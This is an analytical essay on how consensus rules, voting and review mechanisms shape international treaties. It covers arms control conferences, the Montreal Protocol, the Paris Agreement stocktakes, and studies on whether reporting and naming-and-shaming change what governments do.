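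Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise. China and Iran expressed support for a protocol or openness to one, although both had abstained in New York a month earlier. Their statements may have been sincere. But under the consensus rule, when everyone expects Russia to object, other governments can sound constructive at no risk, and outsiders cannot tell which of them would have blocked the text themselves.

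The outcome gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. In Løvold's view, it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any further step. Both descriptions are accurate, because the governments must develop the instrument by consensus.

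The conference also failed in its ordinary job of reviewing how governments carry out the convention. Nakamitsu said that procedural disagreements had prevented the review at a time of more conflicts and more civilian casualties. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and the conference could have asked states about their conduct without reopening them. Russia's objection over observers was part of a dispute about who may speak, but it also helped every party avoid questions about the rules it had already accepted.

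### Whether a failed conference still works

Some diplomats and researchers argue that a final document matters less than it seems, because governments must prepare a position, send officials and explain themselves to their peers whether or not the conference agrees on one. The 2026 NPT conference offers some support for this. Western European governments had to defend hosting American nuclear weapons or relying on them. On 21 May the United States, Britain and France jointly endorsed measures to help detect nuclear tests of any size, a step Kimball credits to French pressure. The treaty's legal obligations also remain in force, as Nakamitsu pointed out, and the IAEA's inspectors can work without a final document.

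Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing". In his view, a treaty depends on its members staying willing to invest in it, and three failures in a row show that the members no longer agree on its basic principles. The danger is that governments could learn from each failure that those who caused it face no consequences.

The 2010 action plan is a good test of both arguments, because governments adopted it by consensus and set dates for some of its actions. If an agreed document makes much difference, the plan should have produced better results than the failed conferences that followed.

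The plan's one clear success was getting all five nuclear-armed states to submit the 2014 reports, which it had requested for that year's preparatory meeting. Setting a particular date and meeting evidently worked even on governments that resist scrutiny. But the reports changed little. The plan called on the nuclear-armed states to cut their arsenals, but in 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after promising to cut it to 180. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2010. The United States and China never ratified the test ban treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

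The plan deserves limited credit for the disarmament that did happen. The United States and Russia brought New START into force in 2011 and met its limits by 2018, but they had signed it a month before the 2010 conference. The plan assigned talks on ending the production of fissile material for bombs to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body that also works by consensus. Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT, blocked the talks there, and they never began.

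The non-proliferation actions did better. More states accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The IAEA, which has its own staff and budget, had been encouraging states to join before 2010 and continued afterwards. No comparable organisation pressed the nuclear-armed states on disarmament between conferences.

The promise of a Middle East conference in 2012 had the most dramatic consequences. Finland agreed to host it, but in November 2012 the United States announced that it could not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on terms. Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, had not agreed to attend. Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in 2013 in protest, and the dispute over a replacement caused the 2015 review conference to fail. The broken promise harmed the review process more than it harmed the governments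 that had failed to deliver the meeting.

The plan's record supports the optimists' view that an adopted document gets governments to explain themselves, and the pessimists' view that it does little to change what they do. It also suggests that repeated failure to adopt documents cannot be the main reason governments ignore their disarmament promises, since they were already ignoring promises in a document they had adopted. Still, without new documents, governments have less to answer for. In 2014 a government could be asked about a report it had promised in 2010, but delegates to the next conference, in 2031, will have few new promises to ask about.

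### Getting round a single objection

#### Voting

The simplest alternative is to vote. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten some controls by majority vote, and CWC members used one to suspend Syria's voting rights. Even the prospect of a vote can help, because a government that knows it will lose has a reason to bargain for something in return. Arab states did so over the Middle East resolution at the 1995 NPT conference, but Russia faced no prospect of a vote in Geneva in 2026.

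A majority can also move a blocked text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, and the Assembly adopted it a few weeks later by 158 votes to 3. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it within a week.

Adopting a treaty is easier than making it work. The test ban treaty has still not taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which non-nuclear states adopted by 122 votes in 2017, is in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its supporters drew on a sentence in the 2010 NPT document about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using nuclear weapons, so that document led to new law, but only for states without nuclear weapons.

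#### Chairs' summaries and recorded disagreement

A president can also publish a summary without asking anyone to approve it, as the 2010 NPT president did with his review of the previous five years. Readers then learn what governments argued about, but no government has to accept the summary's conclusions. Even so, at an NPT preparatory meeting in 2023, Iran objected to listing the chair's summary among the official documents, and the chair withdrew it.

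Parties can instead write their disagreement into the document. The final text of the 1985 NPT review conference recorded that all parties "except for certain States" deeply regretted the failure to conclude a test ban, and then set out the dissenters' view. The United States could accept criticism of its position because the document also stated that position. This approach would probably not have saved the 2026 conference, where the United States and Iran were arguing over whether the text should name Iran at all.

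#### Meeting more often

On the day before the 2026 NPT conference ended, the Netherlands and other states proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three, so that the next review conference could take place in 2030. The proposal found little support. A shorter cycle would reduce the wait after a failure and give governments more frequent occasions to explain themselves, but it would not remove the veto. CCW and BWC parties already meet every year, and a single state can still block agreement each time.

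#### The Oslo process

Governments that want a treaty can also negotiate it without the objectors. The CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, weapons that scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many of the bombs don't explode when they land and can kill civilians years later. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008.

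They met again in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and gathered in Dublin in May 2008 for the final negotiation. The rules there allowed a two-thirds vote, but 107 states adopted the text without one, 15 months after the negotiation began. This again suggests that the possibility of a vote makes agreement easier. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons, and took effect in August 2010.

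The process was fast partly because most of the largest producers and holders of cluster munitions stayed out. The absent states included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea, Brazil, Turkey, Ukraine and Poland. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania, fearing a Russian attack, left the convention in March 2025.

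Britain, France, Germany and Japan still joined the treaty, and its members have destroyed nearly all the stockpiles they declared. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. About 50 states, most of them members of the new treaty, feared that the protocol would make the weapons respectable again, and this time the consensus rule let them block it. Critics of that decision argue that even weak limits on the largest stockpiles would have protected more civilians than a full ban on smaller ones.

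Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now face much the same choice. Løvold concludes from the Geneva conference that they will have to leave the CCW. With 163 states supporting the October resolution, they could probably agree on a text quickly. But the United States, Russia and Israel voted against negotiations, and the Oslo process creates no legal duty to comply for states that stay out.

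## How a review turns into stronger commitments

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty, and the tighter limits bind even governments that voted against them. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their combined efforts every five years, and each then decides for itself what to promise next.

### Adjusting the ozone limits

Under Article 2(9) of the protocol, parties can make an "adjustment", which deepens a cut or brings forward a deadline for a chemical that the protocol already controls. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, lays down these steps:

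1. The protocol's expert panels assess the science and the alternatives.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote.
4. The new limits normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of the decision. They bind every party, and no parliament has to ratify them.

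A proposal that goes to a vote needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, the proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others. Even if 100 developing countries supported it, it would still need 21 of the others.

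In the 1987 version of the article, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the most weight to the countries that used the most. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace this test with separate majorities of rich and poor countries, so that either group could block a change.

In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though the prospect of a vote may have made agreement easier.

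Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. If consensus fails, the protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention (UNEP text), allows the protocol's parties to adopt one by a two-thirds vote, but governments must then ratify it. The amendment normally takes effect once two-thirds of the protocol's parties have done so, and it binds only those that have. A government that joined the protocol knew which chemicals the other parties could regulate, but a new one may affect industries that its parliament never considered, so the government gets to decide again. The United States, for example, ratified the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) almost four years after it took effect.

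The parties used both procedures at their meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amendment took about 25 months, until 10 August 1992, even though it needed only 20 ratifications (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The parties had expected such delays and asked at the same meeting for a faster way to amend protocols (UNEP, *Decision II/16*), but governments have still had to ratify every amendment since.

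### How a 50% cut became a ban

The limits on CFCs changed twice in five years. For developed countries, the three versions allowed the following consumption, as a share of the 1986 level:

| Agreed in | Limits | End of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993; 50% from mid-1998 | No date |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995; 15% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | 1996 |

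A country that used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have used 80,000 in 1996 under the first version and 50,000 under the second. Under the third it could use none, apart from small exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had more time. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a US Environmental Protection Agency page, gives their deadline under the London terms as 2010.

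The 1987 text also made the 50% cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to stop the cut had to build a large coalition, whereas a single government can block a new commitment at an NPT or CCW conference by objecting.

New science and new products made the faster timetable possible. By 1988 scientists had traced the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs and found ozone losses over other parts of the world. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that year that it would stop producing them, and chemical companies were developing replacements.

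In Copenhagen the parties also agreed to end the use of halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1994. They agreed to end the use of two industrial solvents from 1996, according to *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*. The London amendment had brought those solvents under the protocol only two years before the Copenhagen meeting. Once an amendment has added a chemical, the parties that have ratified the amendment can tighten the limits on that chemical by adjustment.

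### The first stocktake and the late pledges

Each new pledge under the Paris Agreement is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) explains that each pledge now covers ten years, so those due in 2025 run to 2035. A majority of governments cannot vote to tighten a country's pledge, and expert reviewers are not allowed to judge whether it is ambitious enough. The global stocktake is supposed to partly make up for these limits by showing governments what their pledges add up to before they write new ones.

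The first stocktake ran for two years in three stages. Governments and researchers supplied information, experts and officials discussed it in technical meetings, and ministers then negotiated the conclusions at the December 2023 climate summit in Dubai. They agreed that global emissions had to fall from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

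Governments also agreed to aim to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. But these aims are collective, and the decision asked countries to contribute "in a nationally determined manner", so no government has a specific share that it could fail to deliver.

The next pledges were due in February 2025, 14 months after Dubai. *UNEP* (2025), by the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that 95% of countries missed the deadline. By the end of September, 64 countries had submitted or announced a pledge. Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had strengthened their targets for 2030, the date of the main Dubai energy goals. A third of the new plans submitted by then expressed support for moving away from fossil fuels.

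The UN climate secretariat analysed 64 new pledges that parties had submitted, which covered about a third of global emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward* (2025). UNEP found that pledges from 60 parties covered 63%, because it also counted targets that governments had announced but not yet filed, including China's. Most of the remaining parties filed over the following months.

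These figures are weak evidence that the stocktake made governments more ambitious. A country can install more solar panels without changing its pledge, so the pledges may understate what the Dubai goals achieved. But the stocktake was meant to influence the pledges, and it changed almost none of the pledges for 2030.

### What the pledges add up to

The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures from UNEP's latest annual *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares governments' plans with the temperature goal. According to the report, it is no longer possible to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In its most favourable pathway, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, with an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

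| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for that pathway | −18% | −45% |
| If countries carry out their pledges in full | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

The pledged cuts for 2035 are therefore between a quarter and a third of what the pathway requires. Emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, measured as carbon dioxide, so the gap in 2035 would be roughly 17.5 to 20 billion tonnes a year. (The UN's estimate that pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035 uses 2019 as its starting point, when emissions were lower.)

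Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Carrying out the pledges in full, and making similar efforts afterwards, would limit it to 2.6°C. Meeting every net-zero target as well would bring it down to about 2.1°C, but many of those targets are due decades after the politicians who set them leave office.

UNEP's 2025 report had projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. The new figure is higher because of the American withdrawal and because researchers revised past emissions upwards, one of the report's authors said in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between pledges and current policies shrank, but largely because the withdrawal led UNEP to stop counting an American pledge that American policies were not going to meet.

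UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Rounds of pledges are five years apart, so a round that changes little allows a lasting increase in warming.

### Antalya and the second stocktake

Governments launched the second stocktake, which will draw on countries' transparency reports, on 18 November 2026 at the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. It begins with collecting information, followed by a technical assessment in 2027 and conclusions at the November 2028 summit, according to Down To Earth's *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (2026). The next pledges are due in 2030 and should run to 2040. The conclusions will come too late to do much about emissions in 2030, and governments still disagree about whether the IPCC's new reports should be ready in time.

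Governments also disagree about what the stocktake may conclude. China and India said it must not be prescriptive and must respect national circumstances. Many developing countries want it to examine whether rich countries have delivered the money and technology they promised, while Denmark and New Zealand pressed for faster action on energy. A conclusion that all of them can accept will probably leave each government largely free to decide what it means for its own pledge.

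The summit ended on 22 November without an overall political decision, after almost 50 extra hours of talks. The draft, called the Antalya Pact, accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. It promoted carbon capture, which opponents feared would be an excuse to keep producing oil and gas. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

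Russia had used the consensus rule in Geneva that month to prevent stronger rules on autonomous weapons, but in Antalya governments that wanted a stronger text used it to block a weak one. The EU wanted the summit to build on the first stocktake and said that consensus alone could not justify a poor outcome, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Blocking the text left the Dubai wording as the latest agreed position on fossil fuels, but supporters of a stronger text also lost a joint statement on 1.5°C and new calls for action on methane and forests.

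Governments adopted several narrower decisions, including one on how to measure adaptation to climate change, but failed to extend a work programme on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft on that programme, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Countries still had a legal duty to submit pledges. The Paris Agreement itself requires the stocktake, so its launch did not depend on the failed text.

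### Why the ozone rules tightened faster

Two of the ozone treaty's advantages came from the nature of the problem it addressed. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and many governments depend on the income from them. A coal company or an oil exporter cannot profit from the switch to solar power as easily as DuPont could from selling a different refrigerant.

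Climate negotiators under the Kyoto Protocol had neither the majority rule nor the automatic entry into force that this procedure provides. Governments agreed in December 2012 on new limits for 2013–2020, but the limits were in an amendment that countries had to ratify. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The ozone treaty also uses funding and trade measures, but these worked partly because the problem was manageable. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. Both joined within two years. Climate finance involves far larger sums. Rich countries agreed in 2024 to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, and in Antalya governments could not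 agree on a baseline for their promise to triple the part meant for adaptation.

The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, to prevent companies from moving production there. A country without its own CFC factories risked losing its suppliers if it stayed out. Similar restrictions would be harder to use for the Paris Agreement, because most countries could find another source of coal or oil, and a general ban on trading with countries outside the agreement would now include the United States.

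The same rules under the protocol produced very different timetables for different chemicals, which helps separate the effect of the procedure from the difficulty of the problem. In Copenhagen in 1992, developed countries agreed to give up CFCs in just over three years but allowed themselves until 2030 to give up HCFCs, a less harmful group of gases that companies were using as replacements. For methyl bromide, which farmers found hard to replace, they agreed only to freeze consumption from 1995. They later tightened the timetables for HCFCs and methyl bromide as alternatives improved. The adjustment procedure let countries act quickly once they were willing, but the cost and availability of alternatives strongly influenced when they were willing.

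Governments would also have been unlikely to accept the ozone voting rule for the climate. In 1987 it gave other countries power over eight chemicals. A similar rule for greenhouse gases would let other countries decide how fast a country must change its power stations, transport and farms. A narrower rule that allowed votes on summit texts might have saved a statement on fossil fuels in Antalya, but it would not have tightened any country's pledge.

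## Whether reporting and review change what governments do

A country that meets its limit under the Montreal Protocol may have done so because of the protocol, or its factories may have been switching to cheaper substitutes anyway. The yearly figures it reports would be the same in both cases. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much of their members' compliance treaties actually cause, and experiments and statistical studies have settled only part of the argument.

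### Breaches by accident and breaches by choice

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally mean to keep their treaties, because a government has usually helped write the text to suit its interests, reconsidering every obligation would take effort, and officials feel some duty to obey the law. When a government breaks a rule, Chayes and Chayes first consider whether the wording was ambiguous, whether the government lacked the means to do what it promised, or whether it needed more time than the treaty allowed, before they look to bad faith.

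Existing treaties provide examples of all three. Arms Trade Treaty members can count their exports in two ways, many BWC officials cannot order a laboratory to hand over its data, and Russia could not close its CFC factories by January 1996. On this view, the report shows where a government has fallen behind, reviewers ask why, and the other parties clarify the rule or pay for help. A fine would do little to help a ministry that lacks the staff to write the report.

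Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it. They reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary, because governments write the rules themselves and often commit to little more than they would have done without a treaty. Such rules can have high compliance without enforcement. They expect governments to be more tempted to cheat as treaties demand more, so deeper commitments would need stronger enforcement.

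Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty. Chayes and Chayes call the general level of compliance "inherently unverifiable by empirical procedures" and treat the good faith of governments as a working assumption. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says the school they founded treats formal enforcement as almost irrelevant because states rarely use sanctions. But sanctions may be rare because the threat of them works, as may also be true of the CWC's challenge inspections.

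The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe allows a more direct test of the three innocent explanations for non-compliance, and its record gives them little support. Its language is clear, and the parties have not disputed what it means. They had enough time to meet their obligations, and those with greater political capacity did not comply better. However, many of the parties are wealthy European states, where a shortage of trained officials was unlikely to be the main problem.

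### What a report adds to the risk of discovery

A simple model helps to show what a review can contribute. Let *g* be what a government gains by breaking a rule, *p* the probability that others discover the breach, and *L* what the government loses if they do, whether in money, trade or standing. A government that weighs only these things complies when

*g* < *pL*.

Suppose *g* is 10 and *L* is 40. If the probability of discovery is 0.2, the expected loss is 8, which is less than *g*, so the government breaks the rule. At 0.3, the expected loss is 12 and it complies. The turning point is 0.25, so a modest improvement in detection can change how a government near that point behaves.

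A report that nobody can check does not provide this improvement. Suppose spies, journalists and defectors would discover a breach with probability 0.2 even if there were no reports. A government that cheats will presumably also lie in its report, and if outsiders have nothing to compare the report with, *p* stays close to 0.2. The Soviet Union was roughly in that position when it filed its false returns on biological weapons.

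Now suppose that reviewers can expose a share *c* of the false reports that would otherwise have gone undetected. The probability of discovery becomes

*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*c*.

If reviewers expose one in eight lies, *p* rises to 0.3 and the government complies. Reviewers can therefore miss most lies and still be useful, but they need some evidence from outside the report.

Under treaties on oil pollution, tankers complied more with a rule that inspectors could easily check than with one they could not. For decades, governments limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and many crews ignored the limits. Rules from the 1970s also required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, but an inspector in port could see whether a ship had them, and a ship without them risked being unable to trade. Nearly all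 owners complied. The new rules raised both the chance of detection (*p*) and the loss from being caught (*L*), so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Some broken promises are easy to detect, but the resulting loss may be too small to deter a government. Everyone can see when a government has missed its deadline for a new climate pledge, so *p* is close to 1. If the government loses only 5 from the embarrassment and gains 10 from the delay, it will still be late. The option of leaving a treaty also limits *L*, since a government need not accept a loss greater than the one it would suffer by withdrawing. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol.

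The model also illustrates the objection about shallow treaties numerically. If *g* is 1 instead of 10, the government complies when *p* is 0.2, and would still comply if *p* were 0.03, because the expected loss of 1.2 is greater than *g*. If it gains nothing by breaking the rule, it complies without any review. Compliance alone therefore doesn't show whether the review affected what the government did.

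Financial help lowers *g* in the same inequality. If other countries cover 3 of the 10 that a government would save by cheating, *g* falls to 7, and the government complies even at the original *p* of 0.2.

The model is also crude in treating a government as one calculating actor, when particular officials write the reports. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, note that administrators may dislike lying, which would make some reports more honest than the model predicts. The model also leaves out governments that want to comply but cannot, for whom a larger *L* would make no difference.

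### Promises are easier to raise than contributions

In theory, even a public review should not change behavior unless it has material consequences. The economist Barrett (2015) called a review without them "cheap talk" in a presentation shortly before the Paris conference, but noted that people in earlier experiments were sensitive to approval and disapproval.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this on 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 39 groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Each group member received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, so contributing a red chip cost a student €1 and brought the whole group only €0.25.

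Contributions to the pool could also prevent a catastrophe that would cost each player €20. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, the catastrophe was certain. Above 50 chips, the probability fell linearly to zero at 100 chips. Each player would have earned €24 if everyone had contributed everything, and €14.50 if everyone had acted selfishly.

The players chose a collective target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. The pledges were not binding. One version had no review. In the other three, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, the grading took place after the pledges, between the two contributions or after the second contribution.

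Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew that grading would follow the pledges or the final contributions. But when grading came early or halfway through, their actual contributions did not differ clearly from those in the version without review.

The best result came from grading at the end. Contributions were 19% higher than without review, and the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. The evidence is weak, because a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 11% of the time if grading had no effect. Players who received their grades at the end had no chips left to contribute, so any effect the grades had came from players expecting them.

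Even in that version, group contributions ranged from only 25 chips to 95, and free riders accounted for much of the difference. Across all versions, the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had almost no members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such members. Other players reduced their own contributions when they saw this, and a bad grade did not stop them.

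Other laboratory work is more encouraging. In a bargaining game inspired by the Paris Agreement, pledge and review left players better off in every setting the experimenters tried, including one where theory predicted no gain. The experimenters thought the process let people who were willing to cooperate find out without risk whether their partners were too. Both games had far fewer than 200 players, however, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment everyone knew exactly what the others had contributed, whereas governments that submit pledges in different formats lack such exact information.

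### Foreign criticism and voters at home

The students in these games had no voters or industries to answer to. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), studied whether criticism from abroad changes what Americans think of their own government. In their main experiment, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Tingley and Tomz randomly varied what the government then did and whether "many countries" said it should be ashamed of itself.

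| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, the government's approval was only nine points higher if it kept its whole promise than if it kept a fifth of it. When other countries criticised it for falling short, the difference was about 30 points. Criticism made little difference when the government did nothing, because most people already disapproved.

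Approval of the 5% cut fell by 24 points among Democrats and by 15 points among Republicans. A further experiment with 2,878 people found no systematic difference between the effects of criticism from allies and from other countries.

A government can reduce the damage by what it says. When the government in the story apologised and promised to do more, the drop shrank from 22 points to eight. Telling other countries to stop meddling helped much less. Having to submit a new climate pledge every five years gives a government regular chances to apologise and promise more, although Tingley and Tomz don't know how long the public would keep accepting this.

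Their estimates probably overstate the effect the Paris reviews can have. Everyone in the treatment group read the criticism, whereas most voters will never hear that a review took place. The criticism was also much harsher than anything expert reviewers are allowed to write or the questions governments ask each other in public. Governments also don't always do what the public approves of. Only 17% of respondents approved of doing nothing after making a pledge, yet the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

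Negotiators are fairly optimistic about naming and shaming. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* (2023), 77% agreed with using the Paris reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. Respondents expected it to work best in countries with strong political institutions, a public worried about climate change and ambitious pledges.

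Those are largely the countries that need the least pressure. The survey also measures only expectations, and the respondents' careers are tied to the negotiations. But they know their own governments well and did not claim that shaming works everywhere.

Publicity can also mobilise opponents of compliance. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) summarised a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an international institution announces that a government's policy breaks the rules. The announcement encourages people who would benefit from compliance, but it also gives those who profit from the current policy more reason to defend it. If the policy's defenders are richer or better organised, the result may be a bigger political fight and no change in policy.

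### What repeated reviews did under the torture convention

The best statistical evidence on what governments do comes from human rights treaties. Parties to the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. A committee of independent experts reads the report, questions officials in public and publishes recommendations.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, followed 154 parties from 1988 to 2014 and measured their conduct with a score covering torture, killings, disappearances and other abuses. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is a standard deviation. Two years after a single review, a country's score was 0.150 higher, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Each additional review in a country's history was associated with an improvement of 0.235.

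That is a modest but real difference. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the military and police leadership. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 in the year after the Orange Revolution.

#### Willing governments report more

Comparing countries that report with countries that don't can be very misleading, because governments that were going to improve anyway may be more likely to report. Suppose that 100 governments join a treaty, and that 50 of them would improve by ten points with or without reporting while the other 50 would not improve at all. If 40 governments from the first group report but only ten from the second do, the reporting countries will improve by eight points on average and the others by two. The six-point difference would look like an effect of reporting, even though reporting had no effect.

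This danger applies to this treaty. In an earlier paper, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons found that whether a government reports depends strongly on its commitment to human rights, its institutional capacity and the practice of its neighbours. Governments also choose whether to join. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* treats joining the convention and complying with it as a joint decision, because a government with effective courts has to expect that they may enforce its commitments.

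To reduce the problem, Creamer and Simmons used each country's wealth, population, institutions, human rights record and past reviews, among other things, to estimate how likely it was to face a review in a given year. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unusual for a country of that kind. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can only correct for things they could measure.

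They also calculated that if reviewed countries had an unmeasured advantage of about 0.1 on the same scale, the effect of an additional review would no longer be statistically significant. Political will to reform that no index captures could plausibly give them that advantage. But some of the selection works against the treaty. Countries that reported started with worse scores than countries that never did, and later overtook them. New democracies, many of them eager to reform, were less likely to report than other governments, perhaps because local groups would use the report against them.

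#### These were more than self-reports

The committee can check a government's report against other accounts. For 49 reporting cycles between 2007 and 2014, it typically received more than five "shadow reports" from campaign groups and national human rights institutions, which members used to question officials. The study therefore supports self-reporting when others can contradict the reports, but offers little evidence about reports that nobody checks.

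Many treaties have no comparable source of information. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, contrasts human rights treaties with the NPT and its inspections. Torture victims and their relatives can tell a campaign group what happened, but a hidden stock of chemicals or warheads may harm nobody until someone uses it, so no local group has reason to know about it.

### Paris and arms control are harder to test

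Researchers cannot yet study the Paris Agreement the way Creamer and Simmons studied torture, because the first round of reviews is still under way. Nearly every country also belongs to the agreement, so there is no good comparison group outside it. Once several rounds are complete, researchers could compare countries that experts happened to review early with similar countries reviewed later, provided that the order did not depend on how willing the countries were to cooperate.

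In arms control, the effect of reporting is hard to measure mainly because of secrecy. Researchers can't tell whether the BWC's forms reduce illegal weapons work without knowing how much of it there is. Some of the most important treaties have also had only two parties, too few for statistical comparison. The evidence therefore comes mostly from individual cases, and people tend to remember those that ended in scandal.

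### How review can influence a government

Pressure from inside a country is the best-supported explanation of how reporting and review change what governments do. The survey experiments show that criticism can change opinion, and the torture study shows improvements where campaign groups had repeated chances to challenge the official account. Creamer and Simmons looked for evidence of this pressure in Latin America, which has active campaign groups and a relatively free press, and found that campaign groups, the media and legislators took up the committee's work. Creamer and Simmons do not expect domestic pressure to work as well in stable autocracies, where people who mobilise risk repression. It also depends on published reports, and most states that file BWC forms do not make them public.

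Bureaucratic learning is plausible but less well tested. Creamer and Simmons found that human rights reports have become more thorough and candid over time, and that more states can collect the data they need. They did not test whether this caused the improvements in conduct. A similar process may occur in companies. When an American law required firms to disclose whether their minerals came from mines held by armed groups in Congo, in most early reports the firm said only that it could not tell. Some firms then began to trace their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify mines.

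Learning by officials would help explain why a single review of a country's record on torture achieved little, while several reviews achieved more. Officials need time to build a database, and it helps if the same people are still there when the next report is due. But campaigners also get better with practice, so the pattern doesn't prove that officials were learning.

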